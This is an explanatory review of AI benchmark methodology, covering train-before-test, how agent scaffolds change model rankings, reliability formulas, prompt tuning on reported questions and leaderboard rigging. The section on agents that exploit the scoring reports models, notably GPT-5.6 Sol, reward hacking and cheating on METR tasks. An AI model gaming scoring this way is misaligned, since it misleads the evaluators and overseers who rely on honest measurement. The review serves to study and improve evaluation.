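The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with training. They left out another because it ranked models under direct evaluation in the opposite order to almost all the others, which they attribute to an odd prompt. Including it would have lowered the average for direct evaluation, so leaving it out probably made the method's improvement look smaller.

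A more serious concern is that the wide range of model sizes may have inflated the agreement between rankings. The largest model in the study had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Ranking children aged 5 to 15 by vocabulary and by arithmetic would produce similar lists because older children do better at both. The lists would agree much less for children in the same school year.

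Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis for groups of models of similar size. The table shows the average tau between benchmarks for each group.

| Parameters | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
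| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Training improved agreement between benchmarks in every group, but agreement was still low in the three groups of larger models. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks would rank about 64 percent of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. Some groups were small, with as few as five models, so the individual figures are imprecise.

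The results for model families show the same pattern. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their average tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models were trained with similar amounts of computation, and their average tau rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to fall within groups of models of similar size. They argue that potential depends strongly on training computation, so comparing models of similar size removes the main difference between them. This explains the numbers well, but it limits how useful the rankings are. A buyer rarely needs a benchmark to know that a 14-billion-parameter model is better than one with 70 million parameters. The harder choice is usually between models of similar size, and there the benchmarks still often disagree after equal training.

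### Potential and released performance

Train-before-test measures how well a model performs after training for a task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Direct evaluation measures how well the model performs as released. Measuring potential is useful to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, but direct evaluation is more relevant to a patient who uses the released model as a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both.

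LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard based on train-before-test, serves people who intend to fine-tune a model themselves. Its introduction compares a weaker student who crammed for a test with a stronger one who arrived underprepared. An employer who offers training would do better to hire the stronger student, but one who needs someone to start tomorrow might reasonably prefer the student who has already studied.

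The difference matters to developers too, because they often must choose which version of an unfinished model to continue with. *No Second Run* (2026) compared snapshots saved during a model's initial training. In one group, the snapshot from step 159,000 ranked first before fine-tuning but third after it, while the one from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

The right measure of a model's danger depends on who can change the model. If a company publishes the parameters, anyone with enough skill can fine-tune the model, so what it could do after fine-tuning is part of the risk. If the company keeps the parameters private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, most outsiders can only use the model as released, although someone who stole the parameters could change it as freely as the company can.

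Outside testers often lack the access they need to train closed models. Even to train a soft prompt, they need access to a model's internals that an ordinary API doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault. They argue that researchers would benefit from more models that outsiders can fine-tune, and that using train-before-test would give companies a reason to offer them.

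That may help in future, but it doesn't provide a way to compare closed models now. In addition, the strongest evidence for train-before-test comes from models released before 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether the same training would make results consistent across benchmarks for much larger models, which have already been trained extensively to answer questions and use tools.

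Fine-tuning makes each benchmark more expensive to run, but Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could use fewer benchmarks if the benchmarks rank models similarly. This would work best for models of very different sizes, since a single benchmark is a poor guide to the others when the models are similar. They also argue that designers should publish training questions with every new benchmark, because many benchmarks lack them.

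### Why prompt tuning can still change a ranking

The prompt experiments compared rankings on the same benchmark before and after tuning the prompts, and giving each model its own best prompt often changed the order of the models. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings on different benchmarks under the same conditions, and found that train-before-test made them more consistent. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

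Here are invented scores for three models on two tests.

| Model | Test 1, as released | Test 2, as released | Test 1, after training | Test 2, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 80 | 78 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 88 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 72 | 70 |

As released, the models rank A, B, C on the first test and B, C, A on the second. Only B and C are in the same order on both tests, so Kendall's tau is −1/3. After training, the models rank B, A, C on both tests, and tau is 1. But training also moves B above A on the first test and A above C on the second, so tau between the rankings before and after training is only 1/3 for each test.

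The increase in agreement between rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 required many models to change places within individual benchmarks, as Qwen1.5-14B did on NQ-Open. These changes make a ranking more valid only if they bring it closer to the models' actual order on the capability it is meant to measure.

Prompt tuning might improve agreement between benchmark rankings less than training does, because it removes less of the original difference in the models' preparation. The closest evidence is the test with five examples in the prompt, which improved agreement much less than training did. But in that test every model received the same kind of prompt, and nobody searched for the best one for each model. Repeating the experiment with individually tuned prompts, on models of similar size, would show whether the new rankings agree across benchmarks or still disagree, but in a different way.

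## Whether model rankings survive a change of agent scaffold

Most of the experiments with tuned prompts and extra training used questions that a model answers in a single response. An agentic task takes many steps, and at each step the scaffold controls what the model sees and what happens to its reply. Several groups have run the same models in different scaffolds and found that the rankings stay much the same on some benchmarks, while on others the ranking from one scaffold poorly predicts the ranking from another.

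### What a scaffold does during one task

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. Suppose it must report the accuracy of the paper's image classifier. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the question, general instructions and a list of tools, such as one for running commands. The model outputs a command to install a missing library. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it and adds the output to a record of the task. It sends this record to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

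Each part of this loop can suit some models better than others. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two scaffolds. One has about 200 words of instructions, which only specify the format of the reply. The other has about 2,000 words and adds worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. A model that plans poorly may need that help, but one that already plans well may do worse if it has to follow a different procedure from its own.

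Scaffolds also differ in how strictly they parse the model's replies. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can request tools in a structured format supported by their own interfaces. Many smaller models have to write the request as ordinary text, which a strict scaffold will reject over a stray comma. A more lenient scaffold would recover the request, so switching to one would help those models most.

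When the record of an agent's earlier steps grows too long for the model to read, some scaffolds delete the oldest entries and others summarise them. Deletion would probably do the most harm to a model that writes a lot at every step, because its record reaches the limit sooner.

When a scaffold has a weakness that affects several models, it changes their ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The typical failures depended more on the scaffold than on the model. Both models tended to fail through faulty reasoning in Goose and to idle until the time ran out in OpenCode.

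### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Until recently there was little data on this, because testers rarely ran several models in the same scaffold, let alone in several scaffolds. To fill the gap, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a public leaderboard, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

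In Online-Mind2Web, one of the benchmarks, agents carry out tasks on live websites, such as filtering the products in a shop. HAL ran it with two scaffolds: BrowserUse, which controls a browser through automation software, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI models with SeeAct. A tester who used only one scaffold would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

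HAL also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general one that works on many. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

In December 2025, after the original study, Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had replaced CORE-Agent, HAL's own scaffold for the benchmark, with one that used Claude Code. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each model solved according to the automatic marking.

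| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 |

Opus 4.5 rose from 42 to 78 percent and from third place to first, while Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last. Two pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and four are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of −1/3.

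Some of this reordering is noise. Each score in the table comes from a single run, and with 45 tasks a score near 50 percent has a standard error of more than 3 tasks. Sonnet 4.5's one-task lead over Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent is well within that error, and Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be chance. The 16 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained are much harder to attribute to chance. The two Opus models were roughly level in CORE-Agent but 36 percentage points apart in Claude Code.

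Greater spending doesn't explain the gain either. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, the Opus 4.5 run cost $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's CORE-Agent scores for the two Sonnet models came from a setting with more reasoning tokens, so the scaffold isn't the only difference in their comparisons.

Kapoor and the HAL team then checked the failures of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code by hand. They accepted eight answers that the automatic grading had wrongly rejected and removed a task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. That raised the score from 78 to 95 percent. The correction was reasonable, but it applied to only one model in one scaffold, so the 95 percent is not comparable with the other models' automatic scores.

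Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the jump. The Claude 4.5 models may be much better tuned to work with Claude Code than earlier models were, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. METR found that Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a simple general scaffold. This gives some support to the second explanation, since tuning for Claude Code should have made the model do better in Claude Code than in the simple scaffold. But METR used different tasks, and nobody has tested the two explanations directly.

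Either way, the result undermined HAL's assumption that one scaffold could serve every model. Kapoor writes that the team had expected models and scaffolds to be loosely coupled. It is now considering scaffolds that suit particular models.

### The same models on coding benchmarks

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists scores for six models both in its own scaffold, Terminus 2, and in a product from the model's developer (OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI). These are the scores in percent for version 2.1 in July 2026.

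| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Fable | 80.4 | 83.1 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | 83.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6 | 78.9 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 66.3 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1 | 69.7 | +3.6 |

The two rankings agree on 12 of the 15 pairs, for a tau of 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable swap places at the top, but each score has an error margin of at least 2 points, which is too large to rank one above the other on either scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro moves further, from fourth place to last, and its score falls by 8.1 points, more than twice the combined margin of its two scores. A developer's own product is evidently not always the best scaffold for its model, and a tester who assumed it was would have underestimated Gemini 3 Pro.

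Faults in a benchmark can affect some combinations of model and scaffold more than others. When Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, most of the combinations it retested improved, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 percent. A model and scaffold may therefore seem poorly matched partly because a task is broken.

SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix 500 real software problems, has a longer history of public entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The thirty best entries spanned only 8.8 points, and no two entries adjacent in rank among them differed significantly.

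Liu and colleagues also tested whether the same scaffolds were best for every model, comparing two scaffolds on two models at a time. One scaffold, from the company EPAM, beat another, SWE-agent, by 95 problems when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 when both used Claude Sonnet 4. The interaction is the difference between those leads, 44 problems. Of the nine such comparisons they could make, six showed a significant interaction after correction for the number of tests. In two of them, the order of the scaffolds reversed when the model changed.

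Those reversals are in the ranking of scaffolds, not of models. The entries also came from teams that chose their own models and kept improving their software. EPAM entered the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds therefore reflects how much work each team had done by a given date.

### Dividing the variation by source

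Judging how much a model ranking depends on the scaffold requires separating the scaffold's effect from the effects of the tasks and of chance. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests of people, does this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources.

If one judge in an essay competition marks every essay 10 points lower than the other judges do, the order of the essays stays the same. But if one judge likes jokes and another hates them, the order depends on who is judging. Adding more judges would average out their tastes, but having one judge read more essays by each writer would not.

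Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents, with scaffolds in the role of judges. Each run of an agent either succeeds or fails. They convert the probability of success p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent and about 1 at 73 percent. They then describe the log-odds of each run as a sum:

log-odds = overall average + task + model + scaffold + task-by-model + task-by-scaffold + model-by-scaffold

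The first four terms cover how hard a task is and how good a model or scaffold is in general. The last three cover particular combinations, such as a model that does unusually well in one scaffold. Each source of variation has an estimated variance, which measures how widely its values are spread.

Model-ranking reliability measures how well a benchmark's ranking would match the order the models would have if one could average over every similar task and scaffold. With V for variance, the formula is

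R = V_M / (V_M + V_TM / t + V_MS / s + V_E / (t × s))

V_M is the variance between models in overall performance. V_TM is the task-by-model variance, which is large if different models succeed at different tasks. V_MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which is large if different models suit different scaffolds. V_E is the remaining variance, including luck in a single run. Hardy and colleagues set it at π²/3, or about 3.29, the standard value for this kind of equation. The number of tasks is t, and the number of scaffolds is s. R ranges from 0 to 1.

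The variance between scaffolds isn't in the formula because a gain shared by all models cancels out when they are compared. Testers can shrink the second and fourth terms of the denominator by adding tasks, but they can shrink V_MS / s only by adding scaffolds.

With unlimited tasks, the reliability therefore cannot rise above

V_M / (V_M + V_MS / s)

Suppose V_M and V_MS are both 1. With two scaffolds the ceiling is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, and with five it is 1 / (1 + 1/5), or 0.83. If V_TM is also 1, the full formula gives these reliabilities.

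| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.81 |

Using ten times as many tasks adds 0.02. Adding three scaffolds adds 0.17 with a quarter as many runs.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely the results from two scaffolds agree when both run the same models on the same tasks:

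R_SS = (V_M + V_TM / t) / (V_M + V_TM / t + V_MS + V_E / t)

The task-by-model variance now counts towards agreement, because a model that suits the chosen tasks benefits in both scaffolds. The model-by-scaffold variance counts against agreement in full, because each ranking uses only one scaffold. In the invented example with 50 tasks, R_SS is about 0.49.

Someone choosing a product needs a different measure, because they want to know which combination of model and scaffold works best. The test should then also detect how good the scaffold is and how well it suits the model. Hardy and colleagues therefore move the variances from both sources to the numerator when they calculate the reliability of rankings of whole systems.

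### What the HAL data show

Hardy and colleagues analysed a later, larger version of HAL, using 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on the same nine benchmarks. They counted different reasoning settings of one model as different models. The next table gives their estimates for each benchmark and the maximum possible with unlimited tasks.

| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Tasks | Ranking of models | Ceiling | Ranking of systems |
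|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 3 | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 2 | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 2 | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
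| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, but their reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. If the models' scores are normally distributed, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.841 puts about 87 percent of model pairs in the same order as their average scores over all similar tasks and scaffolds. At a reliability of 0.148, the figure is about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

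A buyer can therefore trust Online-Mind2Web's ranking of the model and scaffold combinations on its leaderboard, but can't infer from it that one company's model is better at using the web. This fits HAL's earlier finding that Claude and OpenAI models did best in different scaffolds on that benchmark.

Adding more tasks would improve reliability very little. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and an infinite number would raise its reliability by only 0.005.

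Inter-scaffold reliability also varies widely between benchmarks. It is 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, so the scaffold very probably matters more on Online-Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard, but how much it matters on either is much less certain.

The table also seems to understate how much extra scaffolds could raise reliability. Hardy and colleagues present the ceilings as applying to the scaffolds HAL used, which would mean two or three per benchmark. But the ceiling for Online-Mind2Web may describe only one, because the two reliability formulas become identical with one scaffold and unlimited tasks, and their published values are almost the same (0.153 and 0.151). With two scaffolds, a ceiling of 0.153 would imply an inter-scaffold reliability of about 0.08. If the ceiling does describe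 a single scaffold, averaging each model's results over five would raise it to about 0.47.

CORE-Bench Hard has the most consistent rankings, even though switching to Claude Code changed the order of four Claude models. One reason is that HAL ran Claude Code with only those four, while the benchmark's data include 56 combinations of models and scaffolds, so most of the estimate comes from CORE-Agent and the general scaffold. The other is that the models' leaderboard scores range widely, from 4 to 78 percent, which can inflate agreement, as with equal training. Hardy and colleagues note that reliability falls when the models are close together, because V_M shrinks.

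Two scaffolds with similar total scores may solve different tasks. Using combined data from all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 percent probability that success on individual tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A company with a narrow use in mind could therefore gain a lot from changing the scaffold, even if the change doesn't improve the benchmark score.

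### Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks

Often a reader wants to know which model is the best agent in general, and a model may suit one benchmark unusually well, just as it may suit one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues extend the formula to cover this. With unlimited tasks, it becomes

R = V_M / (V_M + V_BM / b + V_MS / s + V_BMS / (b × s))

V_BM is the variance from models that suit particular benchmarks, V_BMS is the variance from models that suit a scaffold only on a particular benchmark, and b is the number of benchmarks.

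Their estimates for the combined data are roughly V_M = 0.608, V_BM = 0.270, V_MS = 0.130 and V_BMS = 0.303. With one benchmark and one scaffold, the formula gives

0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) ≈ 0.46

With nine benchmarks, two of the error terms shrink to a ninth of their size, and reliability rises to about 0.76. Hardy and colleagues, who hold the total number of tasks fixed and allow for uncertainty in the estimates, project an increase from 0.44 to 0.75. Under the bell-curve assumption, the share of pairs ranked in the right order would rise from about 73 to 83 percent.

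Spreading the tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of HAL tests cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. The benefit depends on which benchmarks a tester includes. The estimated reliability fell most when they left out CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best.

A pooled ranking measures a broader capability than any one of the nine benchmarks does, so a firm that wants an agent to repair software has little reason to prefer it to a good test of software repair. Pooling also does not change the V_MS term. By the same arithmetic, using five scaffolds on each of the nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.76 to about 0.91.

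A reliable ranking can still be wrong, so Hardy and colleagues also checked whether their estimates of overall model performance, adjusted for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, predicted rankings on four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for the adjusted estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. The adjusted estimates did better on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive on any of the four.

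### One fixed scaffold or several

Zhu and colleagues argue instead that, because scaffolds influence results, anyone comparing models should keep the scaffold and surroundings the same so that only the model varies. Their main analogy is the wind tunnel, where engineers compare two wing shapes in the same airflow rather than on different aircraft. Developers would remain free to improve their products, because comparing models under controlled conditions answers a different question from comparing products.

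A single standard scaffold removes accidental differences, such as one tester's stricter reading of tool requests. But the low inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web is evidence that a model that does better in one scaffold cannot be assumed to do better in others. With one scaffold, s is 1, so the model-by-scaffold error stays at its full size however carefully everyone follows the standard. The result is a dependable ranking of models in that scaffold, but a small set of standard scaffolds would better support a claim about the models themselves.

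### What these studies leave unmeasured

The estimates from HAL have wide intervals because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate well how much scaffolds vary in general. Of the 13 scaffolds, 11 appeared on only one benchmark. Many combinations of model and scaffold are also missing. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has only 14 combinations for 13 models, so the low reliability there mostly reflects the lack of data on other scaffolds.

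Kapoor and colleagues excluded a τ-bench scaffold from their analysis because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark, but Hardy and colleagues list it among the three they used for τ-bench Airline. This makes the estimate for τ-bench Airline less trustworthy than the estimates for the other benchmarks.

The main limitation for the question of shared elicitation is that nobody tuned HAL's scaffolds to each model. A model may do badly in one of them because of a problem that a competent engineer would fix in an afternoon. The variance V_MS combines such avoidable failures with differences that would remain even with the best tuning. Hardy and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive rankings are to the choice of scaffold, not how models rank under equally strong elicitation. If good engineering removed most of the avoidable failures, the rankings might become more consistent than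 HAL's, or less consistent if some models have more room to improve than others.

Testing whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold would require several independent teams, each building the best scaffold it can for every model. All the teams would get the same working time per model, practice tasks and starting software, including the developers' own products. Some of these products can be used with other companies' models. Terminal-Bench, for example, lists Z-AI's GLM 5.1 running in Claude Code. The organisers would then run the finished scaffolds on unseen tasks at several fixed budgets, repeating the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

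The formula for model-ranking reliability would still apply, with teams in place of scaffolds. If the teams produced similar rankings, the order would reflect the models more than the skill of whoever tuned them. If the rankings differed, one team's results would not be enough to rank the models, however strong its elicitation. Running the same models in one untuned scaffold would show how far tuning changes the order. Testing them on tasks from outside the benchmark would show whether the tuned ranking predicts performance better than the untuned one.

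The models should be close in ability, since the teams' rankings of widely spaced models would largely agree whatever the teams did. Having four teams each run six models three times on 200 tasks would take 14,400 runs at each budget, about half the number in the HAL data. Most of the extra cost would be the engineers' time, because the teams would have to prepare 24 scaffolds.

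## Elicitation that fits the benchmark instead of the capability

If a team can see the test tasks while it builds a scaffold, it will partly tailor the scaffold to them. The score rises, but some of the gain would disappear on other tasks of the same kind. If the team publishes the scaffold, everyone who adopts it gets the same misleading gain. Scores are inflated in much the same way when testers tune prompts on the questions they later report scores for, when developers train models on benchmark data, and when agents find ways to get credit without doing the task.

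### Tuning on the reported questions

Searching for a better prompt can inflate a score even if the search finds nothing useful. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a 200-question test, and the model's long-run accuracy is 70 percent with each of them. The scores will still differ by chance, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 6 points too high on average. The true inflation is smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors correlated. But it tends to grow as an optimizer tries more prompts.

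The remedy is to tune on one set of questions and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 guide recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common. Testers use an exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions to experiment by hand, and a tuning set of 70 to 80 percent of the questions to choose prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score and don't look at them until tuning is finished.

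On a 200-question test, a tester could use 4 questions for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the reported score. The table shows the loss of precision, in percentage points, for models that score about 70 percent.

| Questions in the reported score | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no split) | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
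| 40 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

With 50 questions, the gap between two models would have to be about 18 points to be twice its standard error, compared with 9 points for the full test. The last column treats the two models' errors as independent, which usually overstates the standard error of the gap somewhat because both models answer the same questions. Even so, a tester who follows the guide on a small benchmark gets a less biased but noisier score.

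According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions available for tuning usually matters more. If 46 questions were enough for tuning, the tester could report results on 150 and reduce the standard error to 3.7 points. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR likewise chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set.

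Holding questions back does not protect against quirks that run through the whole benchmark. If every answer is a whole number, a prompt that tells the model to round will help on the reported questions as much as on the tuning questions. Held-out questions also become less useful with repeated use. If ten teams publish scores on the same 50 questions and everyone copies the top-scoring scaffold, they have together tuned on those questions, even if no single team did.

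### Training on benchmark data

Training a model on a benchmark's own questions can inflate its score much further, because the model may memorise the answers. Train-before-test avoids this by using separate practice questions.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of this training a developer would need to put a chosen model at the top of a leaderboard. They treat a leaderboard that combines many datasets as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the candidate models. Training a model on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up while leaving the others in the same order. The bribe takes the same effort however far the candidate moves, so the developer might as well move it to first place in that voter's ranking. They measure the effort needed to win by the number of datasets the developer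 has to train on.

That number depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Some leaderboards use each model's average or median score. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Under pairwise majority, the winner must equal or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

On a hypothetical leaderboard with five datasets, model A scores 64, 69, 74, 79 and 84, model B scores 4 points less on each, and model C comes last on all five. If the leaderboard ranks models by average score, B's developer can win by training on just one dataset. Raising B's worst score from 60 to 100 adds 40 points to its total, and B was only 20 behind. If the leaderboard uses mean win rate, a perfect score counts no more than a narrow win, so B has to beat A on three datasets.

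For average scores, the general rule is to sort the datasets by how many points the model could gain on each, G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ …, and find the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ

where m is the number of datasets and Δ is how far the model's average lies below the leader's.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets each model would need on two real leaderboards. One covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other covered 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the number for the median model.

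| Rule | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The models most likely to be worth manipulating are close contenders. Mean win rate looks by far the hardest rule to manipulate for the median model, but on a leaderboard of thousands that model is far from the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could take or keep first place by training on five tasks or fewer if the leaderboard used average scores. About 22 could do so under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority, although the uncertainty ranges for those two rules overlap. On MMLU, the published percentages imply that two models besides the leader could win by training on five subjects or fewer under average scores, and none could under mean win rate.

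The calculation assumes that training on a dataset always produces a perfect score on it and never lowers scores on others, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. It also assumes that training on one dataset never improves scores on another, and this makes manipulation look harder. The results are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what a developer would have to do. Mean win rate also has a drawback, because adding or removing other models can change the order of two that remain.

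### Agents that exploit the scoring

Agents can sometimes satisfy the scoring code without doing the task. OpenAI calls this reward hacking. METR calls it cheating, which includes exploiting faults in the test environment and using methods the task forbids.

The effect on a score can be large. OpenAI reports that METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

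GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a usable estimate of its time horizon, because the estimate depends on how cheating is scored. In its June report, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
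| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

No way of scoring cheating is clearly right. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 50 percent if the tester discards those attempts. An agent that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have solved the task properly, so its rate without cheating could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Discarding attempts also removes data. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

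Even the 30 percent is a safe minimum only if the tester catches all the cheating, because any missed case still counts as a success. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual reading, and several people then check the flagged runs.

How evaluators treat cheating can also decide a model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours, which counts Sol's cheating as success, would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, but a fair comparison would have to count the other models' cheating as success too.

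METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. For example, an instruction not to give up early might help a model finish long tasks but also encourage it to take shortcuts. If many testers adopted a scaffold with that instruction, their scores would agree and could all be too high.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

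### Checking a gain on fresh questions

Schools face a similar problem when they prepare pupils for important tests. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores greater than pupils' improved mastery of the subject would justify. ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* gives the example of a teacher who should be teaching 500 words but drills the 25 that appear on the test. Suppose a pupil knows 200 of the 500 words, including 10 of the 25, and scores 40 percent. After the drill, the pupil scores 100 percent but knows only 215 words, or 43 percent of the list.

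Researchers usually detect score inflation with an audit test, which covers similar material but has lower stakes, so teachers have less reason to prepare pupils for it. In the United States, they have often used the National Assessment of Educational Progress. If scores rise much faster on the high-stakes test than on the audit test, much of the gain probably came from preparation specific to the high-stakes test.

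The audit questions must differ from the original test in the right ways. Koretz and Béguin use a framework from *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001), which distinguishes reallocation from coaching. Reallocation means spending more time on tested topics and less on others, while coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the subject. One preparation book in Massachusetts advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 because the test's questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually had whole-number answers. A prompt optimizer could find a similar rule in its practice questions, and only questions with other kinds of answer would show that the model had not become better at geometry.

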